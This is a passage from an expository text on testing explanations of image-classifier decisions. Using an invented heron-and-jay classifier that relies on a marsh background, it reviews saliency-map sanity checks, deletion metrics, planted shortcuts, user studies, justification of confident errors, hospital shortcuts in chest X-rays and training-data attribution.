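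| Sparse autoencoder | A "water" feature is active | Whether switching it off changes the label |
| Circuit | The unit h = max(0, W - L) supplies the deciding 6 points | Whether setting h to 0 gives "jay" |
| FaithTrace | "Wetland habitat", or possibly "long neck" if the last layer merges the two | Whether covering the marsh changes the label |
| Concept bottleneck | "Wetland", if it is on the list of concepts; otherwise perhaps a slightly raised neck score | Whether rounding the scores changes the label |
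| Prototype network | The reeds look like the reeds behind a training heron | Whether the match depends on the reeds' colour, texture or surroundings |
| Multimodal model | Perhaps "blue-grey plumage and a long neck, standing near water" | Whether the label and the reason change when the marsh is removed |

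## Testing an explanation on the model and on its readers

The checks in that table apply to one explanation of one label. The method behind the explanation needs testing too, because it could be right about the marsh jay by luck. A careful tester would first check whether the method responds to the network at all, and then whether it picks out the right part of a picture. Even a faithful explanation is of little use if its readers still accept wrong labels, and only an experiment with people can show whether they do.

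### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared maps from several popular methods with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in a picture. Some of them looked strikingly alike. An edge detector has no access to the network, so it can't explain a label, however convincing its outlines are. The researchers proposed two tests of whether a method depends on what the network has learned:

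- Random weights. The tester replaces the network's weights with random numbers, either in one layer at a time or working back from the output until every layer is random, and computes the map again.
- Random labels. The tester shuffles the labels of the training pictures and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. The tester then compares its maps with those of a properly trained network.

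A method fails if its map hardly changes. If an explanation of a diagnosis from a CT scan stays the same after someone assigns the diagnoses at random, it can't explain the link between the scan and the diagnosis.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because each gave nearly the same map however many layers were random. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero as it passes them back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by Grad-CAM's. The stripes, ears and eyes that Guided Grad-CAM brought out in the "tiger cat" may therefore have appeared because they have strong outlines and not because the network relied on them.

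Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. For a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the map still showed the bird's outline after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, and the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Someone who looked only at the map's brightness would probably have missed this change.

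Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, trace this to the step that multiplies the gradient by the picture, which copies the picture's structure into the map whatever the weights are. Suppose random weights turn the heron-and-jay classifier into m = 1 - 2W + L - 3B. For the jay beside the marsh, the gradient times the cue is 6, 0 and 1 for the wetland, neck and plumage before the change, and -2, 0 and -3 after it. A display that ignores signs would colour the wetland and plumage both times and leave the neck blank, because the neck is absent from the picture and its cue is zero, which gives zero when multiplied by any weight.

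### Criticism and revision of the randomisation test

A method can also fail the test because of the pictures used. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a photograph of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. A random network that responds to the digit at all will therefore have a map much like the correct one, and this similarity is not evidence against the method. They designed tasks in which the correct map would look different from a random network's. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell which digits were incomplete. In another, they paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed on these tasks, and its maps marked the right photograph, as did the plain gradient's. Yona and Greenfeld still accept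 the principle that a map should depend on the network, but they worry that almost any method passes when the task is fair, so the test can't show which method is better.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two more faults. One is that noise does very well. A common measure of the similarity between maps A and B contains the factor

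(2 × covariance of A and B + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C)

where C is a constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is small and the test counts the maps as very different, which earns a high mark. Gradients in deep networks tend to be noisy, and this may be part of the reason they did so well in 2018.

The other fault is that randomising a network's upper layers leaves its trained early layers in place. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no choice of weights further up can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy activity past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of one such network, the logits still correlated with the original ones, so a map that changed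 completely would have exaggerated the effect. They also ran an occlusion test on the same methods, which ranked them very differently from the randomisation test, with Guided Backpropagation well ahead of the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, revised the test in two ways. Smooth randomisation averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture, which removes much of the advantage of noisy methods, and starts from the input end of the network. Efficient randomisation makes every layer random at once and calculates

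score = (complexity of the new map - complexity of the old map) / complexity of the old map

where complexity is the entropy of the spread of scores in the map. A positive score means that the map became more disordered, as it should if the network no longer contains anything worth explaining.

Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient on this second test, the reverse of the 2018 result. All ten methods changed to some degree, so all passed in a yes-or-no sense, but none came close to the theoretical limit. A map of random numbers, included as a control, did not always come last. Hedström and colleagues also rated the tests' reliability from 0 to 1. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, depending on the networks and methods, and efficient randomisation scored between 0.55 and 0.74. The newer test is therefore more reliable, but hardly reliable enough to base a ranking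 on.

The test is therefore best used to reject a method. Sarpong and Commey call it necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as a complementary check and acknowledges the test's shortcomings.

### Deleting and inserting pixels

A deletion test removes a picture's pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and records the probability of the original label after each step. If the map is right, the probability falls quickly. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order, and the probability should rise quickly. The usual summary of each test is the area under the probability curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

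Suppose one map of the jay beside the marsh scores the marsh highest and another scores the bird highest, and the bird's only cue is its blue plumage. The table shows the probability of "heron" as each cue is removed or restored.

| Highest score | Deletion steps | Area | Insertion steps | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh | 0.95, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.02, 0.88, 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Bird | 0.95, 0.88, 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.95 | 0.27 |

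The map that highlights the bird fails both tests. Birdwatchers might well prefer it because it marks what the label is supposed to describe, but the classifier based the label on the marsh.

Real maps sometimes do no better than chance. Removing the jay's two cues in random order would give an average deletion area of 0.47, and a map should give a smaller area than that. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) ran this control on images of semiconductor wafers. For one network, DenseNet-121, deleting pixels in the order of the heat map gave an area of 0.544, slightly worse than the 0.508 for random pixels. Without the random control, a reader could not tell that 0.544 is a bad result. For a small vision transformer with a different kind of map, the area was 0.221, compared with 0.480 for random pixels, so that map clearly contained information about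 the network's output.

The probability may also fall because a half-deleted photograph looks odd, rather than because the evidence has gone. One remedy is to delete the highest-scoring pixels from every training picture, train a new network on what remains and measure how far its accuracy drops. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) cites work in which several methods did little better than random rankings on this test.

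A retrained network can learn to rely on different features from the original. If someone removed the marshes from all the heron photographs, a new network could learn to recognise long necks instead. Its accuracy would stay high, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the marsh had never mattered to the old network. Retraining also tests maps only in aggregate, so it can't test the explanation of a single label. An alternative called ROAD needs less computation because it keeps the original network, and it replaces the deleted pixels with values closer to those of real pictures.

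### How far the metrics agree

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, evaluated the tests used to score explanations. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, applied four explanation methods and an edge detector to all 10,000 test pictures, and scored the maps with several versions of the deletion test. When they replaced deleted pixels with the average colour of the dataset, multiplying the gradient by the picture scored best. When they used random colours, SHAP scored best. When they deleted the lowest-scoring pixels first, which should make the probability fall slowly, the order reversed and the edge detector was among the two best.

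The rankings also varied from picture to picture. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the methods rank the same on every picture and about 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector, which was easy to rank. Tomsett and colleagues used a single small network and warn against generalising from it. Still, a method's average score over thousands of pictures is a poor guide to whether its map of one picture is right.

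Two sensible tests can give contradictory results even on the invented classifier. One metric that Tomsett and colleagues examined correlates the scores with the fall in the output when each feature is removed on its own. For the heron in a marsh, the plumage is the only cue whose removal alone changes the output.

| Map of the heron in a marsh | Scores for W, L, B | One-at-a-time correlation (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) |
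|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 3, 3, 1 | -1 | 0.50 |
| Occlusion | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

The Shapley map has the worst possible correlation but the best possible deletion area. The correlation is high when a map predicts the effect of removing each cue on its own, while the deletion area is good when a map finds the cues that matter together. Before picking a metric, a tester has to decide which of these the user needs to know.

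The choice of baseline, meaning the values that replace the masked pixels, can also reverse a result. *Back to the Baseline* argues that rankings from deletion and insertion are highly sensitive to this choice. With a blue-grey baseline that looks like water, the deletion area for the marsh jay becomes 0.93 for the map that marks the marsh and 0.90 for the map that marks the bird, so the wrong map now scores better. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) recommends running such metrics with several baselines.

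*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* lists other choices that affect the result, including the size of the patches and whether the tester tracks the predicted label or the correct one. The choice of label matters a great deal when the classifier is wrong. Removing the marsh raises the probability of "jay", the correct label, from 0.05 to 0.95. A tester who expected that probability to fall would give the map a low score, even though it was right to highlight the marsh.

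Some recent methods optimise the evaluation score directly. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents one that optimises the areas under the insertion and deletion curves. This is reasonable if the curves measure what the user wants, but a good score is then no longer independent evidence that the map is right, so another test is needed. The paper also reports the smallest deletion that changes the predicted label, which is close to the necessary set and easier to interpret than an area.

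### Pictures with partly known answers

All these tests lack a correct map to compare with, so some researchers construct pictures for which they know at least part of the answer. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, arrange four photographs in a square, two from the category to be explained and two from other categories. A good map for "tabby cat" should have its positive scores on the two tabby photographs.

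For ResNet-50, this measure ranked the methods fairly consistently from picture to picture, with an alpha of 0.88 for cats and sports cars and 0.71 for ImageNet as a whole. For VGG-11, an older network, alpha was always below 0.6. Integrated Gradients performed close to chance on most measures. Fresz and colleagues recommend SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation, although no method did well on everything. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network and divides it up at each layer.

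The mosaic test doesn't check which part of the correct quarter a map marks. If every heron photograph contains a marsh, a map that marks only the marsh still gets a perfect score, because the marsh is in the heron's quarter of the square. A method that coloured a single pixel in that quarter would also get a perfect score.

The FunnyBirds benchmark removes whole parts of a bird (the beak, wings, feet, eyes or tail) under controlled conditions and measures how much each part matters to the network. This avoids the ragged pictures that pixel deletion creates. *ConEx* (2026) uses 500 of the benchmark's pictures, from 50 categories, and scores maps on whether they cover all the important parts, cover only those, and differ between categories. The benchmark suits questions about why a network preferred one species to another, but it is less suited to the marsh jay, whose label came from the background.

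### Planting a shortcut

To test whether an explanation would expose a shortcut like the marsh, researchers can train a network to depend on one they have planted. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) describes a case similar to the invented one, in which every bird in the training pictures had sky behind it and every dog had a bamboo forest. The network then sorted pictures of empty sky and empty bamboo forest with 97% accuracy, which showed that it had learned to rely on the backgrounds.

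*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) checked its own faithfulness tests on a network with a planted shortcut. The explanation method that did best on the tests was also the most promising for revealing the shortcut. This result is encouraging but limited evidence for the tests, because it comes from only one such network.

The most thorough experiment of this kind is by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background to the pictures of one category, then measured how often adding the same signal to a clean picture switched the network's label to that category. They classed a network as relying on the shortcut if the label switched more than 85% of the time,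 and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time. The heron-and-jay classifier would score 100%, since adding a marsh to a picture of a jay in a wood always switches its label to "heron".

The researchers compared each map with an ideal map that marked only the tag, both for networks that relied on the tag and for normal networks shown the same tagged pictures. A similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 counts as moderate, and one above 0.75 counts as high.

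| Method | Bone age, relies on tag | Bone age, normal | Dogs, relies on tag | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

SmoothGrad averages the plain gradient over noisy copies of the picture. For networks that relied on the tag, the maps from all four methods matched the tag quite well, and those from Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the randomisation test, matched it best. But on the dog photographs, the maps matched the tag about as well for normal networks, which ignored it, and the plain gradient's maps matched it slightly better. A bright tag on a map was therefore weak evidence that the network had used the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to a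 tester who knew about it.

TCAV raised fewer false alarms. When the researchers included the planted signal among the concepts, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they left the signal out, the scores for the remaining concepts did not distinguish a network that relied on it from a normal one.

A shortcut that nobody suspects is much harder to find. Adebayo and colleagues imitated this situation by looking only at pictures without the planted signal. The invented classifier shows why the tester learns so little from such pictures. With a blank baseline, it has the same Shapley scores as a sound classifier that uses only the neck, m = -4 + 6L + B. Both score 0, 0 and 1 for the jay in a wood, and 0, 6 and 1 for the heron on dry sand. Their maps have to be identical because neither picture contains a marsh. Someone who has never thought of marshes would have to come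 across a marsh picture by chance and then recognise the highlighted background as a problem.

In the experiment, the two kinds of network produced different maps for clean pictures, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42 for the three methods other than Guided Backpropagation. But noisy maps differ between any two networks, and a user normally has no second network to compare.

Adebayo and colleagues advise people who suspect a visible shortcut to choose a picture that contains the shortcut and explain the label it favours. For the marsh jay, that means making a map for "heron" from a picture with a marsh in it, because a map for "jay" from a picture of a wood would not help.

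### Confidence or the map as a warning

If wrong labels tended to come with odd-looking maps, a program could use the maps to flag them. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this on two networks trained on chest X-rays from one American hospital. They examined 303,768 decisions per network at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' positive findings, such as fluid or a collapsed lung, were wrong, so there were many errors to flag.

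For each reported finding, the researchers measured how strongly the map was concentrated on the chest, compared with a map spread evenly over the image. They measured confidence as the distance between the network's score and its cut-off. The table shows how well each quantity separated correct findings from wrong ones for DenseNet-121 with Grad-CAM. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column shows the effect of adding the map to a detector that already used confidence and the agreement between an X-ray and its mirror image.

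| Hospital | Confidence alone | Map alone | Change from adding the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | -0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | -0.023 |

Confidence helped modestly in identifying wrong findings, but the map added nothing to it. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the findings that DenseNet-121 reported were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half lowered that to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps lowered it to 50.3%. At the training hospital, selecting by the map gave a slightly higher error rate than keeping every finding. For the other network, a vision transformer, adding the map changed the result by at most 0.005.

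Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test on both networks, so its maps were not meaningless, but the result shows that a pass guarantees little. Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false finding results from strong apparent evidence, which lies in the chest just as it does for a real finding. The chest drain that Kina and Petersen studied is a shortcut of this kind, because a map that marked it would look sensible.

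The shortcut would be easier to catch this way for the jay beside the marsh. Only 1 of the jay's 7 Shapley points falls on the bird, compared with all 7 for the heron on dry sand. Checking where the points fall can therefore reveal a shortcut outside the object, provided that someone can draw the object's boundary.

The relation between maps and errors also changed between hospitals. At the training hospital, predictions with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, while in Hanoi they were more often right, so a detector tuned at the training hospital did worse in Hanoi. Much of the change probably came from differences in which findings were common. The maps did help with one task, detecting missed findings. After the researchers retuned the detector on local cases, adding the map improved this detection by 0.02 to 0.05 at Stanford for both networks, and in Hanoi for DenseNet-121.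 They think a hospital would do better to use those labelled cases to adjust the cut-offs.

### Trials with readers

A program that measures concentration may fail to detect something a doctor would see. Chaszczewicz (2023) notes in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that even a perfect metric would not be enough, because people usually inspect maps by eye and may draw the wrong conclusion from a good map.

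Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study of clinicians in which a systematically biased model did harm, and showing the clinicians explanations did not offset that harm. Chapagai's team did not run a trial with readers, so its results don't show how radiologists would interpret the maps.

In their 2022 experiment, Adebayo and colleagues tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants saw the outputs of dog-breed classification networks and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend each network for use. Some also saw SmoothGrad maps, some TCAV scores, and some the training pictures that had most influenced the output. A control group saw only the outputs. The researchers told half of the groups about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

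| Shown with the output | Normal network, not warned | Shortcut network, not warned | Normal network, warned | Shortcut network, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the shortcut network. All three explanations lowered its median rating from 4 in the control group to 3, and these differences were statistically significant, but 3 is only the middle of the scale. The people who saw influential training pictures also gave the normal network a 3, so they had become more cautious without getting better at telling the two networks apart.

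The warning alone did not help either. Participants who knew about possible shortcuts but saw no explanation still gave the shortcut network a 4. Participants rejected it only when they had both the warning and TCAV scores, probably because TCAV names the shortcut and gives a number for it.

The earlier experiment with birds on sky and dogs on bamboo raised similar doubts. Participants gave the shortcut network a median rating of 2 with the plain gradient and with SmoothGrad, and 3 with Integrated Gradients, but some still recommended it. They rejected networks with other kinds of fault more firmly. The maps had marked the background, which is easy to excuse because birds do fly in the sky. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* concludes that a method that can mark a shortcut may still not lead to reliable decisions.

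Good scores on the deletion test don't predict that a map will help people. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) compared deletion, insertion and a third metric with how useful the maps were in practice, and found that all three predicted it poorly. Maps helped people on two of its three sets of pictures, but on the third, ImageNet, no method improved on having no map. The maps also highlighted more similar-looking regions for the two categories on ImageNet than on the other sets, so people may have been looking at the right place without seeing what distinguished the two categories. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a large study in which saliency maps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training pictures.

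Asking people about an explanation is a poor substitute for measuring how they use it. Fresz and colleagues warn that users tend to overestimate how well they understand a model, which can distort the results of user studies.

In the experiments with planted shortcuts, people judged a whole network. That is easier in one respect than judging a single classification, because they could look for a pattern across several pictures, which someone who has only the photograph of the marsh jay can't do. The control group in the 2022 experiment didn't see confidence scores, so we can't tell from the ratings whether a map is more useful to a reader than the figure of 0.95.

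A trial to settle this would show one group the label and the confidence, show another group the same plus a map, and count how many wrong labels each group accepted. It would also have to include correct labels given for good reasons, like the one for the heron on dry sand, because otherwise a group that distrusted every label would get the best score.

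## Explaining a confident error, and whether it can be justified

Anyone who looks at the photograph of the marsh jay and recognises a jay will reject the label "heron". They may still want to know why the classifier gave that label with a confidence of 0.95, and whether the mistake was a reasonable one. It helps to keep three claims apart:

- The marsh caused the label. (This is an explanation.)
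- The marsh is good evidence that the bird is a heron. (This is a justification.)
- The bird is a heron.

The bird is clearly not a heron. Removing the marsh changes the label from "heron" to "jay", so the marsh caused the original label. Whether the marsh was good evidence for that label is harder to settle.

### How a wrong label can be justified

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the decision was made. The distinction goes back to expert systems, early AI programs that applied rules written by people. These programs first explained a decision by listing the rules behind it. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) reports that this proved inadequate, so researchers began adding arguments for the decision. Some held that this made people more willing to adopt the systems. The review also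 warns that justification can turn into persuasion.

Most philosophers accept that a justified belief can be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* gives the example of physicists in the late 1700s, who had excellent reasons to believe Newton's theory even though Einstein later showed it was wrong.

The table applies the three claims to four photographs. The invented classifier labels all of them "heron" with a confidence of 0.95.

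| Photograph | Cause of the label | Good evidence, given the whole picture? | Is it a heron? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron on dry sand | Long neck | Yes | Yes |
| Jay in front of a bent branch that looks just like a heron's neck | Apparent long neck | Yes | No |
| Heron with its neck tucked in, in front of a marsh painted on a wall | Painted marsh | No | Yes |
| Jay beside a marsh | Marsh | No | No |

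The jay in front of the branch best supports the claim that a confident error can be justified, because the photograph is misleading, a careful birdwatcher would make the same mistake, and a long neck is the right feature to look for.

With the painted marsh, the label is right only by luck, because the classifier would also have labelled a jay in front of the same wall "heron". The encyclopedia's example of such luck is someone looking at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time. A birdwatcher could justify "heron" well by pointing to the bird's bill and legs, but this would be a false explanation of the classifier's label, because the classifier has no cue for bills or legs.

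### Why the label on the marsh jay is not justified

A shortcut such as the marsh can be good evidence. Suppose the 99 photographs used earlier to tune the temperature show 48 herons in marshes, 47 jays in woods and four jays beside marshes. Someone who knows only that a picture contains a marsh should be about 92% sure that the bird is a heron (48 out of 52), up from 48% without that information.

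But other evidence can defeat it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes two kinds of defeater, which the philosopher John Pollock distinguished. A rebutting defeater, such as the jay's short neck, is a reason to believe the opposite conclusion. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence has its usual connection with the conclusion. Discovering that a marsh is only painted on a wall is undercutting, because it removes the reason for thinking the bird is a heron without suggesting that it is a jay. For Pollock, a conclusion is warranted only if some argument for it remains undefeated given all of one's evidence. The argument from the marsh fails as soon as the bird is in plain view. In the 99 photographs, none of the four birds with a marsh and no long neck is a heron. The sample is tiny, but anyone who knows herons would expect this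 result.

If reeds hid everything except a patch of blue feathers, being 92% sure of "heron" would be reasonable even though the label is wrong, because nothing visible would count against it. The classifier gives both pictures the same label and confidence because it records L = 0 whether the neck is hidden or visibly short.

Some philosophers would object that justification depends on how a belief was formed rather than on the reasons available. On one such view, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. But how reliable the classifier is depends on which photographs we count. It is right about 95 of all 99, 48 of the 52 with a marsh, and none of the four with a marsh and no long neck. Philosophers who hold this view need some way to choose among these figures.

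The overall figure is the right one for deciding whether to use the classifier. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) uses justification in this sense when it argues that nobody is justified in using an unreliable model. The overall figure also makes it reasonable for a user who has only the report to believe "heron". Someone who has the photograph should use the narrowest figure, because it reflects more of the evidence.

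### A procedure for finding the cause

Confident errors have several possible causes, each with a different remedy. The checks below start with the one that takes the least effort, since an early result may make the rest unnecessary.

| Check | Result to look for | What it points to | Result for the marsh jay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the reference label | The reference label is wrong, or the picture also shows what the classifier named | A labelling fault, so the classifier may be right | The bird is a jay and there is no heron |
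| 2. Compare the picture with the training pictures | Hardly any are similar | A guess outside the classifier's experience | Similar to both herons and jays |
| 3. Look for an adversarial change | The label changes back after a slight blur | A pattern too faint to see | Still "heron" |
| 4. Change the suspected cue | The label changes, but control edits leave it alone | A shortcut, or a lookalike if the cue is a proper one | "Jay" without the marsh |
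| 5. Trace the rule to training examples | The most influential pictures share the cue, or have wrong labels | The source of the rule | Herons, nearly all in marshes |
| 6. Count other pictures with the fault | Far more errors with the cue than without it | A systematic fault | 4 of 4 jays wrong with a marsh, 0 of 47 without |

Reference labels are often too narrow. *Not all Failure Modes are Created Equal* (Olmo, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2020) describes a picture with the reference label "television" that shows a person on the screen. One network labelled it "boy", which counted as an error although it correctly described the person.

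For the second check, *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning* (2019) treats each label as a belief and checks whether nearby training examples support it. Its motivation is that a classifier can be confidently wrong about inputs far from its decision boundary. The marsh jay differs by one cue from both a heron in a marsh and a jay in a wood, so its neighbours support both labels equally and don't justify "heron". However, the result depends on which features are used to compare the images.

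Explanations can also go wrong where there is no training data. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (2019) warns that a counterfactual may come from such a region, where the classifier has to extrapolate. It argues that an explanation with no basis in existing medical cases would be useless to a physician and could even be dangerous.

A network could also mistake a jay in a wood for a heron because of an invisible adversarial pattern. A slight blur or a second photograph of the same scene would often remove the pattern. Blurring also removes real detail, so the tester should blur some correctly labelled pictures too and check that they keep their labels.

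If the label depends on a proper feature, as with the branch that looks like a neck, the tester can show the photograph to several people without the label. If most of them also answer "heron", the error probably comes from the photograph.

### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

The best-documented shortcuts come from medicine. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They trained a network on images from both and measured the chance that it ranked a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. The table compares the network with a rule that ranked patients only by hospital.

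| Test images | Method | Chance of correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | Network | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | Hospital only | 0.861 |
| Mount Sinai alone | Network | 0.805 |
| NIH alone | Network | 0.733 |
| Indiana, not used in training | Network | 0.815 |

The network did much better on the combined images than on those from either hospital alone, probably because it could tell the hospitals apart. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, correctly identified it for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One strong cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have hidden which hospital an image came from, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

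Zech and colleagues then varied how useful the shortcut was. Each training set had 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. This is strong evidence that the networks relied on the hospital, although it doesn't establish what caused any single diagnosis. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

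The hospital an X-ray came from is evidence in the same way as the marsh. An image from Mount Sinai was about 28 times as likely to have the label "pneumonia" as one from NIH, but a clear view of healthy lungs should outweigh that. Part of the gap came from the reference labels, because the program that labelled Mount Sinai's images used a looser standard than the other hospitals did. It counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

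*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) is a good example of how to test a suspected cue. The researchers trained networks in the same way as several published COVID-19 detectors, with all the positive X-rays from one source and all the negative ones from another. At new hospitals, the networks lost half their predictive performance. The researchers first considered other reasons for the drop, but simpler networks did no better, and the drop persisted when the researchers counted only cases in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

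Saliency maps and counterfactual images both highlighted the markers for left and right, which differed in style between the two sources. DeGrave and colleagues swapped these markers between positive and negative X-rays, and the predicted odds of COVID-19 changed in the direction they expected. Swapping random patches of the same size, as a control, had a significantly smaller effect. Without this control, the change could have come from pasting in any patch. Someone could test the marsh jay's photograph in the same way by replacing the marsh with woodland and, as a control, separately replacing an equally large part of the picture that contains no marsh.

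Testing at a new hospital can still miss a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex from X-rays taken at new hospitals. If COVID-19 were more common in one sex at both the old and the new hospitals, a network could use sex as a shortcut and still pass the test.

### Tracing the rule to training examples

Editing the photograph shows that the marsh matters, but not how the classifier came to rely on it. Training-data attribution estimates which training examples contributed to a particular output. One simple method compares gradients, which here describe how each weight would have to change to reduce the loss on a picture:

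score = cosine of the angle between the loss gradients of the training picture and the test picture

A positive score means further training on the example would help the network label the test picture correctly, while a negative score means it would make a correct label less likely.

The heron-and-jay classifier has weights -4, 6 and 1. The loss gradient for these weights is (p - y) × (1, max(W, L), B), where p is the probability of "heron" and y is 1 for a heron and 0 for a jay. The table compares four training pictures with the marsh jay, whose gradient is 0.95 × (1, 1, 1).

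| Training picture | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Another jay beside a marsh | 0.95 × (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| Jay in a wood | 0.05 × (1, 0, 1) | 0.82 |
| Heron in a marsh | -0.05 × (1, 1, 1) | -1 |
| Heron on dry sand | -0.05 × (1, 1, 1) | -1 |

The herons are the harmful examples, and anyone who looks through them will see that nearly all stand in marshes. The scores alone don't show this, because a heron on dry sand also gets -1.

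Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, therefore make a saliency map of the training picture, which marks the pixels that most affect the score. They applied the method to a picture of a sheep that a network had labelled "dog". One of the two most harmful training pictures showed a dalmatian that looked rather like the sheep. The other showed a dog and a sheep together, and the map marked the dog.

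Their other example is an error caused by something missing. They added a red square to the training pictures of sheep but not of cows, and the network then often labelled sheep without the square "cow". Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, since the test picture had no square. The most influential training pictures were sheep with the square, and the maps of those pictures highlighted the square. The same approach would help with a classifier that used only the marsh and labelled a heron on dry sand "jay".

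To test the maps, Bacha and George kept only the highest-scoring pixels of a training picture, trained the network on it for one more step, and measured the loss on the test picture. Keeping the top 20% of pixels lowered the loss by 0.078, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The highest-scoring pixels therefore mattered to the next step of training, but this doesn't show that they mattered during the original training. A more direct test would be to change the backgrounds of the influential pictures and retrain the network.

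Bacha and George got worse results with influence functions, an older method that estimates the effect of giving one training example more weight. The training examples it ranked highest were often unusual pictures with a high loss, whatever the test picture showed.

Other recent work suggests limits to how precise these scores are. In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied TRAK, a widely used method that replaces the network with a simpler approximation. They proved that the approximations can cause significant errors but still separate highly influential examples from weakly influential ones. So the scores are good enough to draw up a list of pictures to inspect, but not to say that one picture contributed twice as much as another. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) examines methods that follow the training process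 step by step, and notes that practitioners can't tell how large the error is in a given training run. One source of error is a formula that doesn't match how the network was trained.

*Traceprop* (2026) points out that the usual tracing methods need one or two extra passes through the whole training set, which often takes more computing than fine-tuning the network did. It avoids these passes by saving compressed gradients during training, but the developer has to plan for this in advance. A user who has only the finished classifier and no training pictures can't trace anything.

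### Counting the pictures that share the fault

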